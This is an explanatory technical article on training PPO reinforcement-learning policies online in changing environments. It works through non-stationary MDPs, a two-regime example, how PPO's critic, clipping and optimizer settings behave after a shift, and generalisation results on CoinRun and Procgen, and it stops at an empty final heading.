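# Online training of PPO policies in a changing environment, and what rolling evaluation shows about adaptation

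## What does it mean for a policy's environment to change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. It improves a decision rule in small steps, using data that its current version has just collected.

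Engineers usually train a policy with PPO, stop, and then deploy it. Conditions in deployment may differ from those in training, and they may keep changing, as when a robot's joints wear or customers' tastes shift. One response is online training, in which the policy keeps learning from data that arrive while it is in use. Rolling evaluation checks whether this works by scoring the policy on successive periods, each later than the data it was trained on. Both depend on what has changed, and people use "the environment changes" to mean several different things.

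### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, divide the world into the agent, which learns and decides, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state.

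The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. Each can gives a reward of +1. Running out of battery gives a reward of −3, because someone has to rescue the robot. If the robot searches when its battery is high, the battery stays high with probability $\alpha$ and drops to low with probability $1-\alpha$.

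The agent's aim is a high return, which means the rewards added up over time. Many problems also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Where the interaction falls into separate runs, such as games of chess, each run is an episode.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Here the policy is a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning explains that an optimization algorithm changes the policy's behaviour by adjusting these weights, and PPO is one such algorithm.

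A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the discount and the environment's rules. The rules are the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward function $R(s, a)$, which gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. For the can-collecting robot, the current charge is enough, regardless of how the battery reached it.

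### Rules that depend on the date

An ordinary MDP is stationary, meaning that $P$ and $R$ do not change over time. In a non-stationary MDP they can change, so we write them as $P_t$ and $R_t$. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, count an environment as non-stationary when at least one part that matters for decisions changes over time, for instance when $P_t \neq P_{t+1}$ or $R_t \neq R_{t+1}$. If the robot's battery ages, $\alpha$ falls, which changes $P_t$. If the office manager raises the penalty for a rescue from 3 points to 10, $R_t$ changes but $P_t$ does not.

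(The index can count steps or episodes. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses both, with $r_{t,h}$ for the reward function at step $h$ of episode $t$.)

An environment can be stationary even when its states keep changing. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations differ from step to step, but the same $P$ governs all of them, so the environment is stationary. If the obstacles start to move two cells at a time, or at random, $P$ itself changes. By the same reasoning, Wibowo and colleagues do not count changes that come from learning as changes in the environment, because a policy that improves will reach new states and collect new kinds of data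 even in a stationary environment.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction between virtual and real drift, using the example of a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If a second object appears that the robot should leave alone, the drift is virtual, because the observations are new but the right response to the first object hasn't changed. Real drift occurs if the robot starts being punished for touching the first object, which makes what it learned earlier wrong.

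A change in the environment can also be described as fixed rules plus a variable the agent cannot observe. If a robot's state includes its battery's age, for example, $P$ no longer depends on the date. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) treats the two descriptions as complementary, which seems right. The hidden-variable description is useful when the agent can observe or infer the missing variable, because a single fixed policy may then be able to cover every case. Otherwise, a fixed policy will eventually be wrong, and $P_t$ and $R_t$ are more convenient for describing how.

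### Training, evaluation and live use

A policy runs in three environments. In the training environment, an algorithm changes its weights. In the evaluation environment, someone measures the result. In the live environment, the policy's actions have real consequences and nobody chooses the conditions. People confuse the training and evaluation environments partly because they are often the same simulator with different settings.

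Evaluating a policy in an environment that differs from its training environment tests generalisation. Wibowo and colleagues report results from a benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, in which PPO learned to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, without any noise. Evaluated under the same conditions, the policy had a return of 5751. With random noise of standard deviation 0.10 added to its observations, the return was 901. With noise of the same standard deviation added to its actions instead, it was 3790. Equal standard deviations need not be equally severe disturbances, so this is weak evidence that PPO is more sensitive to observation noise than to action noise. The noisy environment differs from the training environment but is just as stationary, because the noise follows the same distribution at every step. The experiment therefore measures how far the learned behaviour carries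 over, but it doesn't show whether the policy could have learned to cope with the noise.

When the live environment changes, a policy has to adapt, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to experience gathered after the change. Testing adaptation needs a different experimental design, which Wibowo and colleagues used in a small grid world. They trained PPO for 250 episodes among stationary obstacles; then the obstacles began to move, and training continued for another 150 episodes. PPO recovered only a little. In a separate run of the experiment, they instead shifted the agent's field of view by one cell, and PPO returned close to the success rate it had without any change. With only five runs per condition and 150 episodes in which to recover, these results are weak evidence about which change is harder to adapt to. They do show how much performance recovered, which the HalfCheetah results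 cannot.

Success on one kind of test does not reliably predict success on the other. Run and Ding point out that a model can handle a new but stationary task well and still fail when the task changes halfway through. Conversely, a system may cope with familiar switches within a narrow family of environments but generalise badly outside it. Real deployments often pose both problems. For example, a robot policy trained in simulation has to generalise on its first day to friction that differs from the simulator's, and then adapt as the robot's joints wear.

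Running a policy in an evaluation environment does not by itself update its weights. The computer chooses each action by feeding the state through the network and sampling from the resulting probabilities, and neither step changes the weights. A separate program, the optimizer, has to use the recorded states, actions and rewards to work out which change to the weights would raise the return, and then apply it. Without an optimizer, a million steps in a new environment add rewards to the log but leave the policy unchanged. If the optimizer is connected, the evaluation environment becomes a training environment, and its scores no longer describe a frozen policy, which is one whose weights stay fixed.

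(Some networks take recent history as part of their input, so their behaviour can change while the weights do not. That is a form of adaptation too, but the network needs to have acquired the ability beforehand.)

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice as updating a policy's weights in a separate phase, then deploying it with fixed parameters. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and use a toy problem to show its drawbacks. An agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while simulated rust makes the joint increasingly stiff. One learner updated its policy throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the experimenters also saved a frozen copy and ran it without updates.

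The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum but got worse on the rusting one, because a policy from the low-friction period had never learned the larger torques that a stiff joint requires. The learner was Sarsa(λ), an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, and the problem was designed to make freezing look bad. The experiment is therefore good evidence about frozen policies but very little evidence about what PPO would do in the learner's place.

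### Where change comes from, and how it arrives

Behdin and colleagues, who go on to argue that many deployed policies should never stop learning, name four sources of change after deployment.

An agent's own actions can change its environment. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting a certain sort of video can alter what its users like, and it then faces users whose tastes differ from those in its training data. Change can also come from outside processes that the agent doesn't control, as when a machine's hardware ages or demand for taxis varies with the seasons. In other cases, people change the goal. If a regulator tightens a safety limit, behaviour that used to earn a good reward no longer does, although the physical world is the same. Finally, unforeseen situations can arise. For example, a ride-hailing service may face a concert crowd larger than any in its records.

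Only two of the four fit neatly into the notation: outside dynamics change $P_t$, and changed goals change $R_t$. How the recommendation system fits depends on what the state includes. If the state includes users' tastes, a shift in taste is an ordinary transition under a fixed $P$, much like the moving obstacles; if it leaves them out, the same shift looks like a change in the rules. The concert crowd may just be a state that training never reached, with no change in the rules. Behdin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using a formalism in which the environment responds to the entire history and no situation ever recurs exactly. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone fixing a failing policy will want to know whether the rules changed or the state is just unfamiliar, because what the policy learned earlier still holds if the state is unfamiliar but not if the reward has been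 reversed.

Changes also differ in their timing. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) treats the environment as a succession of fixed rules, in which $P_0$ and $R_0$ hold until time $T_0$, then $P_1$ and $R_1$ hold until $T_1$, and so on. Each period is a regime, and an abrupt move from one to the next is a regime shift. Slow drift has no such switch times. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models it with a hidden quantity that follows, for example, a noisy sine wave, so the dynamics change gradually. Because a sine wave returns to its old values, the old dynamics return too, so regimes can recur under drift as well as through sudden switches.

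The timing matters because, as Run and Ding set out, each pattern calls for a different response. After an abrupt shift, the agent should notice quickly and stop relying on old evidence. Under drift, it has to track a moving target through noise, which favours averaging over a fair amount of recent data. When regimes recur, it helps to have kept what worked last time. These requirements conflict. An agent that discards its past at the first sign of change will do well after a permanent shift, but it will have to start again every time an old regime returns.

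### A two-regime example

A tiny problem makes these ideas easier to calculate with. There are two actions, "follow" and "stay out", as in following a price trend or staying out of the market. Each episode lasts one step, so the return is that step's reward. The policy is a single number $p$, the probability of "follow".

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "follow" | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for "stay out" | 0 | 0 |
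| Expected reward | $p$ | $-p$ |
| Best value of $p$ | 1 | 0 |

The policy has learned in regime A and follows with probability $p = 0.95$ when regime B replaces A. Before the change, it earns an average of 0.95 per episode, and the best possible average is 1. Immediately after the change, it earns an average of −0.95, and the best possible average is 0. If the policy is frozen, it will lose an average of 95 points over the next 100 episodes, and running it for longer will not improve its results.

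In Run and Ding's labeling scheme, this is a "reward/abrupt/partial" change. The reward function changes all at once, and the agent isn't told, so it can find out only from the rewards. If the state included the letter of the current regime, the problem would be trivial, because a fixed policy that follows in A and stays out in B would always be right.

Most of the early loss comes from the suddenness of the change. Suppose the reward for "follow" instead fell gradually from +1 to −1, by 0.02 per episode. Run and Ding describe a "variation budget", which adds up the largest change in the rules from each step to the next. It is 2 for both the gradual change and the jump. But over the 100 episodes of the gradual change, the frozen policy would lose only about 1 point in total, because the reward for "follow" stays positive for the first half. Once the change is complete, the policy loses 0.95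 per episode, as it does after the jump.

The two actions also differ in how much they reveal about the regime. "Stay out" earns 0 in both regimes, so only the reward for "follow" can reveal which one is in force. At $p = 0.95$, the first −1 will almost certainly arrive within an episode or two of the switch. But once a policy has learned regime B thoroughly, it may follow with probability only 0.01. If A then returns, the policy will take 100 episodes on average to follow even once, and until it does, its rewards can't reveal the change.

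## How does PPO learn from a live stream of data?

PPO learns in cycles. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm estimates which of its actions did better than expected. An optimizer then makes those actions more probable and the others less so. PPO discards the data and starts again with the new policy. A cycle can take seconds in a fast simulator but days or years on a live system, where the environment may change before the cycle ends.

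### One PPO cycle

PPO, as described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), begins each cycle by running the current policy, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, in $N$ copies of the environment for $T$ steps each. It records every state, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave each action it took. These $NT$ steps form the batch.

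PPO then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. This requires a second network, the critic, which predicts the return $V(s)$ that the policy will earn from state $s$. The critic's error over a single step is

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted. The term $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is a prediction that takes the place of all later rewards, which have not arrived yet. Researchers call this substitution bootstrapping.

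Most PPO programs combine these errors by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of a 2015 paper by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one real reward and the critic's prediction of the rest. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce the noise but bias the estimate if the critic is wrong. When a batch ends mid-episode, the sum stops there, and the critic's prediction for the last state replaces the remaining rewards.

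The next step is to change the policy. For each recorded action, PPO divides its probability under the new weights $\theta$ by $q_t$, the probability it had under $\theta_{\text{old}}$ when the policy took it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{q_t}$$

This probability ratio starts at 1. The optimizer tries to increase the clipped objective, averaged over the batch:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

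With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good action improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2, and lowering the probability of a bad action improves it only until the ratio falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the ratio in the wrong direction. If a bad action's ratio has risen to 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the ratio back down.

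Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO scored 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping, it scored −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task.

The critic learns at the same time, by reducing its squared error against a target return $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ calculated from the batch. Many versions also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random enough to keep trying different actions. The full objective is

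$$L_t = L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t), \qquad S[\pi](s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weight of each part. The optimizer goes through the batch several times (each pass is an epoch) in small portions called minibatches. Then PPO throws the batch away.

PPO needs on-policy data because the advantages compare each action with the old policy's average behaviour in the states that policy visited. A changed policy visits different states and has a different average. The probability ratio corrects for the new action probabilities but not for the new states, so each batch is useful for only a few epochs, while the policy stays close to the old one.

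Stable Baselines3 is a widely used open-source library whose current documentation is for release 2.9.0. Its *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* sets the defaults to 2,048 steps from each copy of the environment, minibatches of 64, 10 epochs, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a constant learning rate of 0.0003. With a single copy, each batch therefore produces 320 small optimizer steps. The entropy weight $c_2$ is 0, so nothing rewards the policy for continuing to explore unless the user changes that setting.

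### The two-regime example after the switch

When regime B replaces regime A, the policy still follows with probability 0.95, but "follow" now earns −1 and "stay out" earns 0. The critic still predicts 0.95, the average reward it learned in regime A. Because each episode lasts one step, the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, which is −1.95 for "follow" and −0.95 for "stay out".

Both numbers are negative, so even the right action looks worse than expected, and each "stay out" in the batch pushes the policy towards following more. The average push is still correct. In 100 episodes with 95 follows and 5 stay-outs, each "follow" contributes −1.95 × 0.05, or about −0.10, to the push on the log-odds of following, and each "stay out" contributes −0.95 × −0.95, or about +0.90. The total is −4.75, which pushes the policy towards following less. An accurate critic, which would predict −0.95,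 would change the individual contributions but not the total.

A stale baseline makes a one-step gradient noisier without biasing it. Here, the standard deviation of one episode's contribution is 0.22, compared with 0.20 with an accurate critic.

Stable Baselines3 also normalises the advantages by default, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Over the whole batch the mean is −1.90 and the standard deviation 0.218, which turns the advantages into about −0.23 for "follow" and +4.4 for "stay out". An accurate critic would lead to the same two numbers, because subtracting the mean removes any error that is equal for all actions. But it removes information too. If a batch happens to contain only follows, every normalised advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, however badly the batch went. (The library normalises each minibatch of 64 separately, so the actual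 values scatter around these.)

The clip now limits how far the policy moves. "Stay out" has the large advantage, but its samples stop contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.06, where its ratio reaches 1.2. After that, only the "follow" samples contribute, with their much smaller advantage, until their ratio reaches 0.8 at $p = 0.76$. If every update stops exactly there, the first three batches go as follows.

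| Batch | $p$ during the batch | Advantage of "follow" | Advantage of "stay out" | $p$ after the update | Points lost over 2,048 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.23 | +4.36 | 0.76 | 1,946 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −0.56 | +1.78 | 0.61 | 1,556 |
| 3 | 0.61 | −0.80 | +1.25 | 0.49 | 1,245 |

The policy has lost about 4,700 points by the time it stays out slightly more often than it follows. With batches of 100 episodes, it would lose about 230 points over the same three updates.

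Real updates may be larger or smaller than this. Clipping "removes the incentive" to leave the interval, as Schulman and colleagues put it in the 2017 paper, but it does not set a hard limit. PPO calculates the gradient before each optimizer step, so a large step can go past the boundary, and the clipped term does not pull the policy back. Updates for other states can also change the probability, because all states share the same weights. According to a comment in Stable Baselines3, clipping is not enough to prevent large updates. The library has an additional limit on the divergence between the old and new policies, but it is off by default.

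An update can also stop well short of the boundary. Adam, the optimizer that PPO usually uses, typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. If the policy's only weight were the log-odds of following, 320 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 would lower $p$ from 0.95 to only about 0.945. A neural network policy can change much faster because thousands of weights shift together.

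### When rewards arrive late

The stale critic did little harm above because each episode lasted one step. In tasks with longer episodes, the critic also supplies the values of later states, and errors in those values don't average out.

Suppose "follow" means buying a position and selling it $k$ steps later, with the whole reward arriving at the sale. In regime B the sale loses 1 point, but the critic still values every state in which the policy holds the position at +1. Ignoring discounting, GAE credits buying with $1 - 2\lambda^k$ and staying out with 0, before subtracting the same baseline from both. At $\lambda = 1$ buying gets the correct credit of −1. At $\lambda = 0$ it gets +1, so PPO would learn to buy more. At the default of 0.95, the credit is nearly right (−0.90) if the sale comes one step later, but it is positive if the sale comes 14 or more steps later, and PPO would again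 learn to buy more.

More data collected under the same critic would not help. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than noise in the 2015 paper because noise shrinks as the sample grows, whereas bias can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data. The critic has to be retrained first, and its targets in Stable Baselines3 blend real rewards with its old predictions, so the correction spreads backwards from the sale over several batches. Raising $\lambda$ would speed this up but make the advantages noisier.

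*Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the critic is a bottleneck. The researchers trained simulated walking robots while changing the floor's friction every 500,000 steps. In one variant, they replaced PPO's critic with one that also estimates its own uncertainty, which should rise when the dynamics change, and changed nothing else. Average return over training rose from 2,406 to 2,658. In a second set of tasks, in which joints gradually lost and regained their strength, it rose from 2,133 to 2,643. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bias, and the researchers attribute the gain largely to a critic that stays able to learn.

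Live rewards can also arrive late. A lender learns whether a loan was good only years after making it, when the batch has already closed. Until the outcome is known, the program can either leave the loan out of the batch or use the critic's prediction in place of the outcome. Some deployments never measure a reward, so PPO has nothing to learn from in them. Behdin and colleagues therefore limit their case for continual learning to "measurable deployment".

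### One stream and no resets

In one of the 2017 paper's tasks, a simulated humanoid chased a moving target in 128 parallel copies of the environment. Each copy ran for 512 steps per batch, so a batch held 65,536 steps. A single robot would need 128 times as long to collect that many steps, and they would be less varied because they would come from one continuous stretch of experience.

*Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that most industrial sites have only one copy of a system. Even when a site has several, the machines are unlikely to wear in the same way, so data from one may not describe another.

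PPO also needs a lot of data, which makes learning from a live stream slow. *ExRL* (2026) compares PPO with an off-policy method, which reuses old data, for learning how many steps of a planned movement a robot arm should carry out before planning again. In simulation, the off-policy method passed 90% success within about 3 million environment steps, while PPO was still below 40% after about 40 million. One robot making 20 decisions a second would have to move without interruption for about 23 days to collect PPO's 40 million steps, compared with less than two days for the off-policy method's 3 million. The task did not change during training, so the comparison measures how much data each method needs to learn, not how well it adapts.

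Simulators also reset a robot that falls over, so the next episode starts cleanly. A live robot stays down until it learns to get up or someone helps, and meanwhile the batch fills with data collected while it lies on the floor. PPO can run without resets if the critic's prediction replaces the missing end of the episode. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) does this for a simulated foraging task, treating the agent's life as one endless run with an update every 512 steps. Its policy and critic also receive the time as an input, which can help when change follows a pattern but helps little with a shift that has never happened before.

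### Data that go out of date

Discarding each batch wastes data in a fixed environment, but it has an advantage in a changing one. Off-policy methods keep old transitions in a replay buffer, so they may keep learning from rules that no longer hold. Störck and colleagues tested this on six small simulated tasks whose dynamics or rewards changed during training, giving every algorithm a single copy of the environment. PPO earned the highest average return on three tasks. Of the other three, it failed to learn one, and its return dropped sharply late in training on another. Overall, PPO finished slightly behind their own off-policy method, but the difference was not statistically significant. On-policy data are therefore a reasonable choice for a changing environment, though they don't guarantee good performance.

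What the policy and critic learned under the old regime remains in their weights after PPO discards the batch. A batch can also go out of date while PPO is still collecting it. If regime B replaces A exactly halfway through a batch, "follow" earns +1 in the first half and −1 in the second, for an average of 0, which is also what "stay out" earns. On average, the update then doesn't shift the policy toward either action, and the policy starts the next 2,048 episodes still following 95% of the time.

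PPO's policies do not improve steadily during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* that the final policy can be considerably worse than the best one produced along the way. They tested a well-established on-policy actor-critic method, from the same family as PPO, on standard control tasks. In a simulator, an experimenter can save many versions of a policy and keep the best, but in live use every intermediate policy makes real decisions, even when it is worse than an earlier one.

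### Exploration at real cost

As the two-regime example showed, the policy has to try an action for PPO to learn that the action has become better. In live use, a bad trial can lose money or break a gearbox, rather than just waste computing time as it would in a simulator.

In the same example, suppose a policy in regime B still chooses "follow" 5% of the time so that it can detect a return to regime A. These trials lose 5 points per 100 episodes. If regime A returns, the policy will take 20 episodes on average to try "follow", compared with 100 if it chose "follow" 1% of the time. Whether the trials are worthwhile depends on how often regime A returns, which may be unknown.

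PPO's entropy bonus could sustain such checks, but the usual weights are too small here. With unnormalised advantages, the weight $c_2$ would have to be about 0.34 to hold $p$ at 0.05. The 2017 paper used 0.01 for Atari games, and at that weight the policy would practically stop following changes in the environment.

For robots, PPO usually explores by adding random noise to each movement, and the noise tends to shrink during training. In the 2017 humanoid experiments, a schedule cut the noise's standard deviation from about 0.50 to 0.20. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) shows that shrinking the noise also affects the stability of later updates. Under fairly mild assumptions, as the noise level $\sigma$ approaches zero, PPO's gradients grow at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$, and the curvature of the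 objective grows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. By that rule, the humanoid schedule would make the gradients about 2.5 times larger and the curvature about six times greater. When curvature is high, only small steps are safe. A policy that has finished training may therefore explore too little to detect a change, and may be easily destabilized when PPO starts updating it again.

### Settings left over from training

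Training programs often reduce the learning rate as they go. For Atari games, Schulman and colleagues lowered both the step size and the clipping range $\epsilon$ linearly to zero. Resuming such a run with its final settings leaves the policy unchanged, because the learning rate is zero. Stable Baselines3 uses a constant rate by default. Choosing a new rate is difficult because one large enough for fast recovery may also damage a policy that still works.

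For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. With the usual settings, the first average adjusts in about 10 steps and the second in about 1,000, or roughly three of the library's default batches. If a regime shift makes the gradients ten times larger, the second average lags behind, and for a while Adam takes steps about five times their normal size. Clearing the averages, or making them adjust at the same speed, reduces the problem.

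In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this account. They locked one leg of a simulated four-legged robot that had been trained with PPO to walk. Without further training, the policy reached its goal in 6% of trials. When PPO training continued for 500,000 steps under the original conditions and then with the locked leg, the success rate recovered to a peak of 41%. When training skipped those 500,000 steps and began on the locked leg with a newly initialized Adam optimizer, the peak was 49%.

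However, the fresh version also used a higher learning rate, and with five runs per version, the difference between versions is within the spread between runs. This is only weak evidence that Adam's old averages caused the damage.

Input normalisation causes a slower problem. Networks learn faster when every input has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, so programs subtract a running mean and divide by a running standard deviation. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) gives the usual rule for the mean:

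$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{s_n - \mu_{n-1}}{n}$$

The running mean gives the $n$-th observation a weight of $1/n$. If a sensor's average reading moves from 0 to 1 after a million training steps, the running mean reaches only 0.01 ten thousand steps later, and takes a million steps from the change to reach 0.5.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, criticise this kind of lifetime average, which Stable Baselines3 uses, for neglecting shifts, and replace it with one that gives recent episodes more weight. They tested the replacement with Q-learning, another type of algorithm, so its benefit for PPO remains to be shown. One drawback is that the same physical reading becomes a different input as the averages move, so weights that suited the old scale may produce the wrong output. A fast average can even hide the change from the policy. If the sensor's new level is the only sign of a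 new regime, subtracting that level removes the sign.

The opposite choice is to freeze the statistics, and Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* provides a switch for this. The inputs then keep their old meaning but may drift outside the range the network was trained on. Either way, the team has to save the statistics with the policy, or a restarted program will feed wrongly scaled inputs to a network with the correct weights.

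### Getting enough data

A policy that makes one trading decision per day collects about 252 steps a year. At the default batch size of 2,048, PPO would update it once every eight years.

The simplest remedy is to shorten the batch. With 64 steps per batch, the trading policy would update about four times a year. But the random error in each update would be nearly six times as large, and rare actions may be missing from a batch. In the two-regime example, 36% of batches of 20 episodes contain no "stay out" actions, so they provide no learning signal after normalisation.

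Vitchutripop and colleagues took the extreme approach of updating after every step, using an actor-critic algorithm other than PPO. With an optimizer that limits the size of each update, the algorithm peaked at 97% on the locked-leg task, far above PPO. With Adam it reached only 19%, below PPO, so frequent updates help only if something keeps them stable. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube, even the best version peaked at 78% and then declined to around 20%.

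Another option is to use finer data. US stock markets are open for 390 minutes a day, so a policy that decides every minute fills a batch in just over five days. But this changes the policy, which can now trade hundreds of times a day and pay fees each time. It also shortens its horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than about 100 steps away count for little, and 100 steps is now less than two hours instead of five months. Restoring the old horizon would require $\gamma \approx 0.99997$, which brings back the problem of long delays. The batch also covers only about five days of trading, which may all belong to one regime.

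A team can also replay history by letting the current policy trade through past prices repeatedly. The data are on-policy because the current policy chooses the actions, and the team can calculate what each choice would have earned from the price record. This works only if the policy's own trades would not have moved the prices. It doesn't work for a robot, whose log contains the result of the action it took but not of the alternatives. Replay also trains the policy on old regimes. If the last 2,048 trading days consist of seven years of regime A followed by one year of B, "follow" earned an average of +0.75, and PPO will learn to keep following.

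Simulators provide unlimited data, parallel copies and resets, with no risk of injury. But a simulator differs from the real system, and a change in the real system can suddenly widen that gap. To simulate a worn joint for training, engineers have to know that the joint is worn and roughly by how much. A market simulator fitted to regime A will keep giving a reward of +1 for "follow" after the real market has switched to regime B.

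## How well does a frozen policy work in conditions it was not trained on?

Live data are slow and expensive to collect, so many teams train a policy in a simulator and then freeze it. Even a policy that will keep learning has to work tolerably well before its first update. Zero-shot generalisation is how well a policy performs in new conditions without further training. PPO policies can generalise well to new conditions of a familiar kind, but this often takes thousands of varied training examples. Policies that succeed there do not reliably succeed in conditions of a different kind.

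### Contexts and the generalisation gap

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem with a contextual MDP. A context $c$ is whatever distinguishes one version of the environment from another, such as a floor's friction or the layout of a game level. It can affect the transitions, the rewards, the starting state and what the agent observes. It can change only between episodes. The policy may or may not observe the context.

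If $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, the policy's return over a distribution $p$ of contexts is the average

$$J_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[J_c(\pi)\right]$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between this average over the training contexts and over the test contexts:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

A robot with an average return of 90 on its training floors and 60 on new floors has a gap of 30.

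The gap's significance depends on where the new floors came from. If someone picked the training and test floors at random from the same factory, the test contexts are new but come from the same distribution. If the training floors were dry and the test floors are icy, the test contexts lie outside the training distribution, and the policy has to extrapolate. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows a common current practice of using a separate test set for each case, without updating the weights during either test.

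A regime can also be treated as a context. But a live policy trains on past regimes and then meets later ones, so nothing guarantees that the two come from the same distribution. (Tests on successive time windows, which a later section covers, keep this order; a random split does not.)

### Counting training levels

The best-known measurements come from video games that generate levels from a seed number, giving researchers an almost endless supply of contexts. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. They then measured how often the frozen policies succeeded on the training levels and on new levels from the same generator.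 The table gives success rates in percent for some of the training sets.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

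When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of them but failed a third of new levels. With 4,000 training levels, the larger network's gap between training and new levels shrank to about 2 percentage points. Closing the gap took far more training examples for random mazes. Policies trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap did not close until the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

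Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to a set of 16 games called Procgen. PPO overfitted to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and each episode ended at the first failure. Policies became competent over the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A team that trains a trading policy by replaying a single price history many times runs a similar risk, since a high return on that history may come from memorising it.

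### What a small gap can hide

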